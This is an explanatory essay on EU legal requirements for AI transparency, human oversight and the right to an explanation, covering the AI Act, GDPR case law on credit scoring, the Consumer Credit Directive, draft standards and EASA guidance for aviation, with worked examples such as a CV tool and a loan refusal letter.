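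Finally, overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state. The Act gives a stop button as an example. For the CV tool, a safe state would mean that no further rejections go out and recruiters can still open every application.

A deployer of a remote biometric identification system, which recognises people at a distance, generally may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for uses such as policing and border control.

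### What the deployer must do with the information

Under Article 26, deployers must take technical and organisational measures to follow the instructions for use, which makes those instructions binding in practice. They must also assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An airline that tells its recruiters to question the tool's scores, but criticises those whose shortlists differ from the tool's, has not given them the authority the article requires.

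Deployers have several other duties that depend on what the provider tells them:

- If they control the input data, they must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.
- They must monitor the system on the basis of the instructions. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority.
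- They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
- They must use the Article 13 information in any data protection impact assessment that the GDPR requires.

An employer must also tell workers' representatives and affected workers before it uses a high-risk system in the workplace. This would apply to the airline if existing staff could use the tool to apply for promotion. The airline must separately tell applicants that it is using the tool on them.

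These duties pressure both companies to get the instructions right. If the provider supplies only the vague entry, the airline can follow it exactly and still reject qualified applicants with career breaks. If the provider supplies the adequate entry but the airline gives its recruiters no time to read those CVs, the airline itself would breach Article 26.

Article 26 lets financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law. Banks that use AI for credit scoring must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27, which must describe how the bank implements human oversight according to the instructions for use. In November 2026 the Commission published a draft template for these assessments, with feedback open until 15 January 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Deployers will have to use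 the final version and notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

### Does the Act require explanation techniques?

A provider could supply every item listed in Article 13(3) and still leave recruiters unable to find out why one applicant scored 0.62 and another 0.41. Scholars disagree about whether that provider would comply with the Act. Some think good documentation is enough. Others read Article 13(1) as imposing a duty of result, so the provider of an opaque model breaches it if deployers cannot interpret the output, however good the manual is.

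Cecilia Panigutti and colleagues at the Commission's Joint Research Centre made the best-known argument for the documentation reading in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the draft Act neither required explanation techniques nor banned black-box models, and that it relied on transparency, including documentation, and on human oversight. They noted that researchers were still working on explanation techniques, which had technical limitations. One co-author, Gabriele Mazzini, had led the drafting of the Commission's proposal, so the paper is good evidence of what the drafters intended. However, it was not an official position, and the legislators later changed the text.

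The final wording supports this reading in several places. Articles 13 and 14 do not name any explanation technique, such as feature attribution, which scores each input's contribution to an output. Article 14(4)(c) mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account, whereas the 2021 proposal introduced them with "in particular". The words "where applicable" in Article 13(3)(b)(iv) would also have no purpose if every system needed an explanation function.

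The legislative history supports the same conclusion. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed that providers should use all available state-of-the-art technical means to make outputs interpretable, but the final Act left this out.

Francesco Sovrano and colleagues were closer to the other reading in *Metrics, Explainability and the European AI Act Proposal* (2022). They argued that the proposal set minimum requirements for the explainability of high-risk systems and examined how to measure whether technical explanations met them. Their paper also concerned the draft, but the disputed sentence, the first in Article 13(1), has hardly changed since.

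The first sentence of Article 13(1) is the strongest textual support for a duty of result. It requires providers to design systems so as to *ensure* enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output. Article 13(1) would add little if documentation were always enough, because a separate paragraph covers the instructions for use. Article 14(4)(c) refers to interpreting the output "correctly", which a recruiter can fail to do even after reading the manual. Under Article 16, the provider must ensure that its system complies and demonstrate this on an authority's reasoned request. Recital 72 adds that deployers should be able to understand how a system works.

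Supporters of the documentation reading can answer most of these points. A provider can meet a design duty with reliable probabilities, warnings about unreadable CVs and a clear screen, none of which explains the model's inner workings. A recital can't create a duty, and a general description might be enough for deployers to understand how a system works.

Supporters of a duty of result have a good answer to the argument from legislative history. Parliament's text would have required providers to use every available technique, even one that made no difference to the deployer. Rejecting that text left providers free to choose their methods, but they must still achieve the result in Article 13(1).

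The European Commission warns on its *AI Act* page that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged in hiring. This could mean that the Act is supposed to end such opacity, or that the legislators knew about it and chose to regulate opaque systems without banning them.

The wording best fits a duty of result that leaves the method open. The required result is that deployers can interpret and use the output, which is less than understanding the model. For the CV tool, the adequate entry largely achieves this. A recruiter who sees 0.62 next to a two-year career break knows that the score is probably too low, even without an explanation of how the network calculated it.

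Documentation works less well for errors the provider did not anticipate. Suppose the tool scores an applicant highly because it counted "flight attendant recruitment software", which the applicant used to sell, as experience as a flight attendant. No manual will list this error, but the highlighted passages might expose it if they accurately reflect what the model computed. Under Article 14(4)(a), overseers should be able to detect "unexpected performance", so a provider whose tool does not highlight passages would need to show that recruiters can catch these errors another way, such as by reading the CV.

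Adding an explanation technique doesn't guarantee compliance either. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt et al., 2022) argues that post hoc explanations are unsuitable when the party giving the explanation and the party receiving it have opposing interests. Different methods can give different explanations of the same output, and the explaining party can choose among them. A provider and a deployer share more interests than an airline and a rejected applicant do, but the provider still wants to sell its product. An authority should therefore ask for evidence that the highlighted passages help recruiters find errors.

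### Standards and guidelines still in preparation

Harmonised standards could settle much of this dispute in practice, because systems that meet them are presumed to conform to the requirements they cover. Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) of CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards organisations, is responsible for drafting them.

JTC 21 originally planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in one document, prEN 18229-1, according to the scope published by ISS, Serbia's standards institute. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard. The committee has since divided the material into three parts:

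- Part 1 now deals only with logging, according to iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework*, a catalogue entry for the draft.
- Part 2, prEN 18229-2, contains requirements and guidance on transparency for organisations that market AI systems or put them into service. It isn't specific to any sector, as StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* notes.
- Part 3, prEN 18229-3, covers human oversight. Germany's standards body published it on 7 August 2026, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 7 October 2026 as the end of the public enquiry, the stage at which national members and stakeholders comment.

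All three parts were still in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), published that month on a Luxembourg government portal. A standard gives a presumption of conformity only after it has been published and the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, so drafts give none.

The contents list in DIN's edition of Part 3 follows Article 14 closely. It lists separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and on moving the system to a safe state. It divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Other clauses cover the time available to react, overload, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible.

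Two clauses are especially relevant to the CV tool. One covers both awareness of automation bias and testing for it, which suggests that the standard may require more than the wording of Article 14 does. The other covers support and training material to help overseers interpret outputs. None of the headings mentions an explanation technique, so the draft does not appear to require a particular one.

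If Part 3 skips the formal vote, providers could begin by following a version that still has problems commenters pointed out in 2026. A fast-track procedure, which CEN and CENELEC (2025) described as exceptional and temporary, allows a draft to skip the vote if the enquiry result is positive. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version.

The secrecy of the process has also drawn criticism. European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, whose office investigates maladministration in EU institutions, called on the Commission to act on how standards organisations develop these standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026, published on 27 November).

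ISO/IEC 12792:2025 sets out a taxonomy of the information that different people may need about an AI system. A provider could use it as a checklist when writing instructions for use. ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025 describes methods for making models explainable and relates them to the objectives of different stakeholders over a system's life. This technical specification gives guidance on choosing a method but does not make any method compulsory. Neither document gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Portail Qualité lists ISO/IEC 42105, on human oversight, as still in development.

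The Commission planned to publish guidelines during 2026 on the high-risk requirements in Articles 8 to 15 and on the obligations of providers and deployers, according to its list as reproduced in EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk and leave the requirements to future guidelines, which had apparently not appeared by late November 2026.

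Providers therefore have to make their own decisions for now. Article 17 requires them to record in their quality management system how they will meet any requirement that harmonised standards do not fully cover. For the CV tool, that record should explain why the provider chose its error measures and its highlighting function, and include the results of any tests with recruiters.

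## What a person affected by a decision must be told

The bank receives the AI system's instructions for use, but a customer whose loan it refused never sees them. Three EU laws determine what the customer can find out. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, the GDPR covers decisions that a computer makes on its own, and a directive on consumer credit covers automated checks on borrowers. These laws overlap, and Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right.

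### Who can ask, and about which decisions

The right to an explanation in Article 86(1) belongs to "any affected person". Nizioł (2025) argues in *The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure* that this includes companies. That would rarely matter in lending, where Annex III lists only systems that assess natural persons. A company might rely on the right if a court used an AI system to help apply the law to its case.

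The affected person has to ask the deployer, so the customer writes to the bank even if a software company built the model. The decision must meet four conditions:

- The deployer took it on the basis of the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III.
- The system does not fall under point 2 of that annex, which covers critical infrastructure.
- The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.
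- The person considers that this has an adverse impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Nizioł reads the first condition as covering both fully automated decisions and those a person makes with the help of the system's output. The wording supports this, since a deployer that must explain the system's "role" in a procedure may well have used it for only part of it. Recital 171 is slightly narrower, referring to decisions based "mainly" on the output. If a score was one of many factors in a bank's decision, the bank could cite the recital to argue that it owes no explanation, although a recital can't override the article.

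The fourth condition depends on the person's own opinion. Nizioł concludes that the right could therefore apply to almost every decision that uses a high-risk system. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), an opinion piece from a Dutch research programme, treats the condition more as a filter against trivial cases, such as software that sorts documents. The words "they consider" support Nizioł's reading. But whether the effect is significant is a separate and objective test, which the refusal of a €15,000 loan should pass.

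AlgoSoc also warns that companies may misuse the exemptions in Article 6(3) to avoid giving explanations. The danger is smaller for credit and hiring tools because they normally profile people, and tools that profile people cannot be exempt.

### The two things the deployer must explain

The deployer must give the affected person a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure. The bank must therefore say when it used the score, what happens above the cut-off, and whether the reviewer could depart from the result.

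The explanation must also cover the main elements of the decision. A bank that writes "our system rated you as high-risk" describes part of the system's role but gives no reason for the rating. If the reviewer also relied on something outside the model, such as a payslip that did not match the bank statements, the explanation should include it.

Recital 171 says that an explanation under Article 86 should give people a basis for exercising their rights. Article 86 does not prescribe a format or require an account of the model's inner workings. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people that they are using an Annex III system on them, and Recital 93 says that this notice should mention the right to an explanation.

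### Where Article 86 does not apply

Article 86 does not apply to the systems listed in point 2 of Annex III, which are safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act gives no reason for this exclusion. Most of these systems control equipment and do not assess individuals, but a household that loses its electricity because of one has no right to an explanation under Article 86.

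Article 86(2) allows exceptions and restrictions under EU law, or under national law that complies with EU law. For example, a national law might let the police withhold details of how a system assessed evidence during an investigation.

Article 86(3) has the greatest practical effect. It makes Article 86 apply only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the right elsewhere. BEUC accepts in a footnote to its position paper that Article 86 will not apply if the GDPR's right to an explanation does. But the words "to the extent" suggest that Article 86 could still cover what the other law leaves out, such as the system's role in a longer procedure. On either reading, the bank has to look at the GDPR first.

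### What the GDPR adds

Under the GDPR, the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The bank is both the controller of its customer's data and the deployer of its model.

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22(2) allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

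Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets people ask whether a controller makes automated decisions about them. If it does, they can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

Neither article contains the word "explanation", which appears only in recital 71. Scholars disagreed for years about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) has since answered much of the question in two cases about credit scores.

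### SCHUFA: a score can be a decision

The CJEU's *Case C-634/21* (2023) is usually known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), it was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her her data and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA sent her the score and a broad outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse took no action against SCHUFA, and OQ went to court.

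The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on the score. The German court had found that a bank almost always refuses the loan when the score is too low. The CJEU reasoned that a narrower reading would leave people unprotected. Under that reading, the agency would owe no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the bank generally could not give one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

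As a result, such scoring is unlawful unless one of the exceptions in Article 22(2) applies. The Court left the German court to decide whether German law provided one.

The ruling's effect on a bank that scores its own customers is less clear, because no third party is involved and the bank has all the information. The decision probably falls outside Article 22 if a reviewer weighs the whole file, but probably not if the reviewer almost always follows the score. Guidelines that EU data protection authorities revised in 2018 require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The bank should therefore record how often its reviewers depart from the score.

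A similar gap could arise under Article 86. A lender that buys a finished score might argue that it is not the AI system's deployer because it does not operate it, while the agency that produced the score might argue that the lender made the decision. The Court's reasoning in SCHUFA would weigh against letting both avoid the duty to explain the decision.

### Dun & Bradstreet: what a meaningful explanation contains

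The CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency challenged the order, citing trade secrets, but lost in 2019. It had told CK little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information was also hard to reconcile with what had happened, since it showed that CK had very good credit standing. The agency sent her nothing further after losing, and the City of Vienna declined to enforce the judgment because it considered the information sufficient.

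CK went to court again. A court-appointed expert thought that the agency should disclose the following:

- CK's personal data and the value that she received for each factor;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value;
- scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result.

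In a case referred by a Vienna court, the CJEU ruled that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the automated decision-making mechanism and its result. The controller must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data so that the person can understand which of their data was used. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible.

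The Court compared the word "meaningful" across the GDPR's language versions. Some use words closer to "useful" or "relevant", and others stress the information's importance. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so an explanation that is easy to read but useless to the recipient is not enough.

A complex formula or a detailed description of every step fails this test because it isn't concise and intelligible. A bank that sent a customer every weight in its neural network would not have explained its decision. The Court also held that a controller must give an explanation even if its system is hard to understand.

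The judgment suggests using a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the inputs would have changed the outcome. For profiling like that in CK's case, the Court said the Vienna court *could* find it sufficient to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This does not make counterfactuals sufficient in every case, since a sentence about one input does not, for example, show which other data the controller used. If the agency's real assessment of CK differed from the one it had sent her, the agency also had to explain how it had reached the real one.

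CK's right to check her data comes from the general right of access, in another part of Article 15(1). That right also covers the credit profile itself and applies whether or not the decision was automated.

### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied access if it would compromise a business or trade secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person can see.

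The Court did not reject trade secrecy as a reason for withholding details. Under Recital 63 of the GDPR, access should not adversely affect trade secrets, but protecting them should not lead to a refusal of all information. Member states cannot decide the balance in advance for every case.

The judgment contains no detailed procedure for disclosing the information. A bank that withholds information should at least tell the customer and explain why. In 2019 the Austrian court criticised Dun & Bradstreet for not doing so.

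The conflict may also be smaller than companies fear. Customers have little use for a network's weights, and the CJEU does not require a controller to disclose a full algorithm. Cut-offs are more sensitive, because competitors could copy them and applicants could arrange their finances to fall just below them.

### The right to an explanation in consumer credit

The Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, gives borrowers a separate right. Member states had to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026. The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages, so it applies to the customer's request for €15,000.

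Under Article 18(8), a consumer can ask for human intervention if the lender's creditworthiness assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data. The consumer can then obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing, its significance, and its effects on the decision. The consumer can also express a view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

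The word "involves" makes this right wider than the GDPR's, because it still applies when an employee makes the final decision. However, a directive takes effect through national law, so the customer relies on the rules of the country concerned.

| | AI Act, Article 86 | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Those based on the output of an Annex III high-risk system, except point 2 | Those based solely on automated processing of personal data | Creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing of personal data |
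| If a person makes the final decision | Still applies | Usually does not apply, unless a score largely determines the outcome | Still applies |
| Who must explain | The deployer | The controller, which can be a credit agency | The lender |
| Content | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The logic involved, its significance and expected consequences | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision |
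| Right to contest or obtain a review | None in the article | Yes, in contract and consent cases | Yes |
| Status | Binding, but may not apply before December 2027 | Binding and in force | Binding on member states, which implement it in national law |

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR on 19 November 2025, as the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* records. They are part of a different Digital Omnibus from the one that amended the AI Act in July 2026.

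The proposal would have turned Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into a list of permitted cases. It would also have allowed automated decisions that are necessary for a contract even if a person could have made them. People would have kept the right to contest decisions, but lenders would have found it easier to justify automating them.

*EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Arendt, also describes provisions on charging for access requests or refusing them. The GDPR already allows both if a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The Commission wanted to extend this to cases where people abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A lender might try to use the extension against a customer who wants an explanation in order to sue.

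Member state governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, objected to parts of the proposal. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, wrote in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the first Council draft appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The Council's draft negotiating mandate from June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), still contained amendments to 14 articles of the GDPR.

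Member states agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes the position's provisions on sensitive data and AI training but mentions no change to Article 22. Negotiations could not start until Parliament had also agreed a position, and its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. EU leaders wanted a deal by the end of 2026, which looks unlikely. The existing Articles 15 and 22 apply in the meantime.

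### How much does Article 86 add?

BEUC considers Article 86 central to accountability under the AI Act. It argues that the reasoning in Dun & Bradstreet also applies to Article 86, because the CJEU defined the GDPR's right to an explanation by what people need to use their other rights. An explanation under the AI Act should therefore help people recognise breaches of that Act, such as ineffective human oversight or biased data, so that they can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85.

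Recital 171 supports the general idea, but BEUC's list goes beyond what the article requires. A deployer has to explain the individual decision but doesn't have to explain how the provider collected its data or validated the model. A rejected applicant is also unlikely to detect bias from a single letter, even if it explains the decision well.

BEUC wants official guidelines to encourage deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to require deployers who think they owe no explanation to reply promptly with their reasons. Article 86 of the AI Act requires neither. Its enforcement is also less certain than the GDPR's. A breach of Article 15 or 22 of the GDPR can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Act sets maximum fines for breaches of certain articles, but not for Article 86, so any penalty depends on national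 law.

AlgoSoc argues that the new right to an explanation adds little in practice. The Commission left it out of its 2021 proposal, the GDPR already covers many of the same decisions, and Article 86(3) gives the GDPR priority. The piece predates Dun & Bradstreet, which increased the overlap by confirming that the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. In consumer credit, the Consumer Credit Directive covers most of what the GDPR does not.

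The argument is much weaker outside consumer credit. Suppose the airline's recruiter genuinely considers an applicant's CV and their score of 0.41, then rejects them. The GDPR's right to an explanation probably doesn't apply because a person made the decision, and neither does the credit directive. Article 86 could be the applicant's only right under these three laws to learn why they were rejected. The same is true of many decisions about school admissions and public benefits. Article 86 could also help people who apply for a mortgage, or sole traders who want a business loan, if an employee makes the final decision.

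AlgoSoc recognises much of this, giving the example of public bodies that use algorithms to select people whom officials then investigate for fraud. It also points out that Article 86 can apply where a system uses no personal data.

Article 86 therefore adds little for the bank's customer but considerably more for the airline's applicant. It gives only a right to information, so an applicant who learns that a career break counted against them would need another law, such as one against discrimination, to challenge the rejection.

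### Writing the bank's letter

All the figures in this example are invented. The bank refuses loans if its model estimates a default risk above 0.25. Two facts in the customer's file matter most: the customer has been in their current job for less than 12 months (A) and owes more than €4,000 on credit cards (B). The model takes both as yes-or-no inputs. The other 28 inputs stay the same in every row of the table.

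| Short job history (A) | High card balance (B) | Estimated risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.70 | Refuse (the actual case) |
| Yes | No | 0.20 | Approve |
| No | Yes | 0.30 | Refuse |
| No | No | 0.10 | Approve |

With A and B equal to 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the four results fit one formula:

risk = 0.10 + 0.10A + 0.20B + 0.30AB

The last term applies only when both facts are present. Removing B subtracts 0.20 and the combined effect of 0.30, which lowers the risk from 0.70 to 0.20 and reverses the refusal. Removing A subtracts 0.10 and the combined effect, which leaves the risk at 0.30, still above the limit.

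A letter that gave "short job history and high card balance" as the reasons would be accurate but could mislead the customer. They might wait until they had completed a year in the job, apply again with the same card balance and be refused again. A letter that mentioned only the card balance would leave out a fact that raised the estimate from 0.30 to 0.70. At 0.30 the case would have been close to the limit, and the reviewer might have approved it.

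The bank could write this instead:

> We have decided not to give you the €15,000 loan you applied for on 3 March. A computer model estimated a 70% risk that you would fall at least three months behind with your payments within two years, and we normally refuse a loan if the estimate is above 25%. An employee then reviewed your file. She could have approved the loan despite the estimate, but she found no mistakes in the data and no other reason to approve it. Two facts raised the estimate most. You owe €6,200 on credit cards, and the model treats anything over €4,000 as high. You have also been in your job for seven months, and the model treats less than 12 months as short. Together, these facts raised the estimate much more than either would have alone. If you had owed €4,000 or less and nothing else had been different, the estimate would have been 20%, and we would not have refused the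 loan because of it. If you had been in your job for at least 12 months but still owed €6,200, the estimate would have been 30%, and we would normally still have refused. We cannot promise the same result for a future application, because your circumstances or our model may change. The attached page lists all 30 pieces of information the model used and where we got them. Please tell us if any are wrong. We will keep the estimate for 12 months and will not share it with other lenders. You can reply to this letter to give us your view or to ask another employee to review the decision. You can also complain to the data protection authority.

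The table checks this draft against each legal test.

| Test | What the letter contains | What the bank still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| The system's role (Article 86) | The estimate, the 25% limit and the employee's power to depart from it | Whether reviewers ever use that power |
| Main elements of the decision (Article 86) | The two facts and how each affected the result | Whether the employee relied on anything else |
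| Procedure and principles actually applied (GDPR) | How the bank went from the data to the refusal | Whether the 20% and 30% come from the same version of the model as the 70% |
| Personal data used (GDPR) | The attached list | Whether it includes data that the bank inferred |
| Concise and intelligible (GDPR) | Plain language and no formula | Whether real customers understand it |
| Significance and consequences (GDPR) | The refusal, and how long the bank keeps the estimate | Whether the bank uses the estimate for anything else |
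| Ability to contest (GDPR and directive) | An invitation to correct data, give a view and ask for a review | Whether the second employee has the authority to change the decision |
| Logic and risks of the processing (directive) | The logic, but nothing about the risks | The letter needs another sentence |

The missing sentence could follow the 70% estimate: "The model can be wrong about you, since by its estimate about 30 in 100 people with records like yours will not fall that far behind." The bank should be careful about claiming a measured error rate for such customers, because it refuses most of them and so rarely finds out whether they would have paid.

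The 20% estimate for paying down the card balance assumes that nothing else changes. If the customer uses savings to pay off part of the balance, and the model also takes savings into account, the estimate could be higher than 20%. The bank should calculate realistic alternatives before suggesting that paying off the cards would be enough. It doesn't need to state in the letter how much each of the two facts contributed to the 70%, which would require another method, such as Shapley values.

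The bank might object that the 25% limit is a trade secret. It could probably leave the limit out, because the customer would still know which change would have reversed the decision. The €4,000 figure is harder to leave out, because without it the customer would know only that the balance was "too high". If the bank considers that figure secret too, under Dun & Bradstreet it must let the data protection authority or a court decide whether the customer can see it.

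## What pilots, controllers and maintenance engineers need during operations

An airliner's crew may have less than a minute to decide. EASA's *Concept Paper* therefore covers when an explanation should appear and how long it should be, as well as what it should contain.

Issue 02 of this guidance contains ten objectives on operational explainability, numbered EXP-10 to EXP-19, and suggests ways to meet six of them. EASA may refer to the objectives in individual certification projects.

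### How the need for explanation changes with the AI level

EASA sorts AI systems into levels by how the end user and the system share decisions and actions. At Level 1, the end user makes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2, the system can choose and carry out actions, but the end user oversees it fully and can override it at any time. At Level 3, the system has full authority to decide and act.

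| Level | Example | What the end user needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | A cockpit display with improved detection of nearby traffic | Nothing beyond existing human-factors rules |
| 1B, human assistance | An adviser that proposes the best diversion airport | Enough explanation to use the output in a decision |
| 2A, cooperation | An assistant that configures the aircraft for its approach | Enough to work with the system on a task they have divided in advance |
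| 2B, collaboration | A virtual co-pilot on a single-pilot flight | Enough to discuss options and negotiate with the system |
| 3A, advanced automation with a human safeguard | Several drones that one person on the ground manages | Enough to override the system when necessary |
| 3B, advanced automation without supervision | A fully autonomous flight | No explanation, because there is no end user |

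The existing rules that apply at Level 1A are much stronger in the cockpit than in the control room. For large aeroplanes, the certification specification CS 25.1302 requires a flight deck design that prevents crew errors as far as possible and helps crews manage the rest. EASA acknowledges that the main EU regulation on air traffic management has no human-factors requirements for equipment design, and instead refers suppliers to assessment methods from the European air traffic bodies SESAR and Eurocontrol.

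A Level 1A classification saves the applicant work, so certifiers should examine it carefully. EASA reserves it for systems that do not change how the end user works. If pilots start turning the aircraft because of what an improved traffic display shows, the display no longer qualifies.

The same product can also move between levels. An air traffic control tool that proposes a new heading is at Level 1B if the controller decides whether to use the heading and gives the instruction. If the tool itself sent the heading to the aircraft, it would be at Level 2.

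Level 1B is likely to matter most in the next few years. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA expects no approvals at Levels 2 or 3A before 2035.

### The ten objectives

To assess explainability in practice, EASA divides it into five attributes. Seven of the ten objectives each belong to one of these attributes. EXP-10 comes before those seven, and the last two objectives concern monitoring. These two refer to the operational design domain, the set of operating conditions for which the model's performance is guaranteed.

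| Attribute | Objective | What the applicant should do | Does EASA suggest how? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | EXP-10 | Work out what explanation each task-relevant output needs | No |
| Understandability | EXP-11 | Present explanations clearly and unambiguously | Yes |
| Relevance | EXP-12 | Choose content that lets end users judge whether a decision or action is appropriate | Yes |
| Level of abstraction | EXP-13 | Match the amount of detail to the task, the situation, and the end user's expertise and trust | Yes |
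| Level of abstraction | EXP-14 | Let end users adjust the detail, if the system can be customised | Yes |
| Timeliness | EXP-15 | Decide when the explanation will be available | Yes |
| Timeliness | EXP-16 | Let end users ask for an explanation or for more detail | Yes |
| Validity | EXP-17 | Ensure that the explanation is valid | No |
| None (monitoring) | EXP-18 | Give end users procedures for when inputs leave the operational design domain or confidence is low | No |
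| None (monitoring) | EXP-19 | Tell end users about unsafe operating conditions in time for them to act | No |

A screen that lists only the advantages of the recommended airport does not pass the test in EXP-12. It gives the crew reasons to accept the recommendation but does not help them judge whether it is the right choice. They also need to know why the system rejected the other airports.

EASA suggests six kinds of content that could help an explanation pass this test. It presents them as a first set of possibilities, not a minimum. For a diversion adviser they might look like this:

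- **Goals:** the adviser is looking for the safest landing, not the cheapest flight.
- **Historical perspective:** it learned mainly from flights in Europe, so it has little experience of other regions.
- **Usual way of reasoning:** it gives more weight to crosswind than to flight time.
- **Contextual elements:** a runway has closed at one of the airports.
- **Strategic aspects:** it has accepted a longer flight in exchange for a lower crosswind.
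- **Sources:** it used a weather forecast that is 30 minutes old.

EASA illustrates the need for sources with the example of two pilots assessing the weather. If they work from different data, they may disagree without knowing why.

The most useful content for an explanation varies by profession. A maintenance engineer may care most about the system's history, such as which engines it was trained on. Ramco, a maintenance software company, notes in *AI Trustworthiness in MRO Software* that a fault predictor trained on one engine type can become much less accurate when an airline uses it on a mixed fleet. A controller who receives a proposed heading is more likely to want context, such as which other aircraft limit the options.

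### How much detail to give

A longer explanation can improve understanding, but it takes more of the end user's time and attention. EASA expects novices to need more detail than experienced staff, and everyone to need concise explanations in an emergency. A maintenance engineer with an hour to inspect a part can use information that would distract a pilot.

Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* that controllers found a display of an agent's complete plans helpful but also "a lot to interpret".

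EASA suggests that designers set a default level of detail for explanations, let end users choose their own, or have the system adapt to the situation within fixed limits. Automatic adaptation suits a cockpit because pilots have little time to change settings in an emergency, but it could confuse a crew who expect to find the same information in the same place.

EASA's treatment of trust is less convincing. It observes that people who trust a system may accept less detail, and those who don't may ask for more. If the display followed these preferences, a pilot who trusts the system too much would see the least of the information that could reveal a mistake. It would be safer to keep the main reason for the system's advice and any warnings on the screen at every level of detail.

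### When to explain, and when to wait

Pilots who learn in training how a system works can often work out why it made a recommendation. EASA calls this "latent" explainability. For example, a crew who know that the adviser always rejects closed runways do not need a message explaining why a closed airport is missing from the list. Pilots may also need to know their airline's own settings, such as a preference for airports where it has engineers.

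Latent explainability takes up no space on the screen, but it relies on the system behaving as the instructor described. After a software update, the crew could confidently rely on an explanation that is no longer correct. EASA told Halldale that its proposed rules would not allow certified systems to learn during operations and that updates would go through a controlled process. That would be a good time to check whether the training material is still correct.

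During flight, the right time to inform the crew depends on what the system is about to do. A Level 2 system that can lower the landing gear should notify the crew before doing so, because the extra drag changes how the aircraft flies and an unexpected action could startle them. Information about long-term strategy can appear while the system is acting.

EASA also gives four cases in which the explanation can come afterwards: the end user asks for it then, the applicant has a justified reason to schedule it then, the system provides it to reinforce trust and update the end user's picture of the situation, or the situation is time-critical. In time-critical situations, EASA sees no need for or benefit from a real-time explanation. Reading one would take a pilot's attention off the instruments, and an explanation that arrives too late to affect the decision only distracts the pilot.

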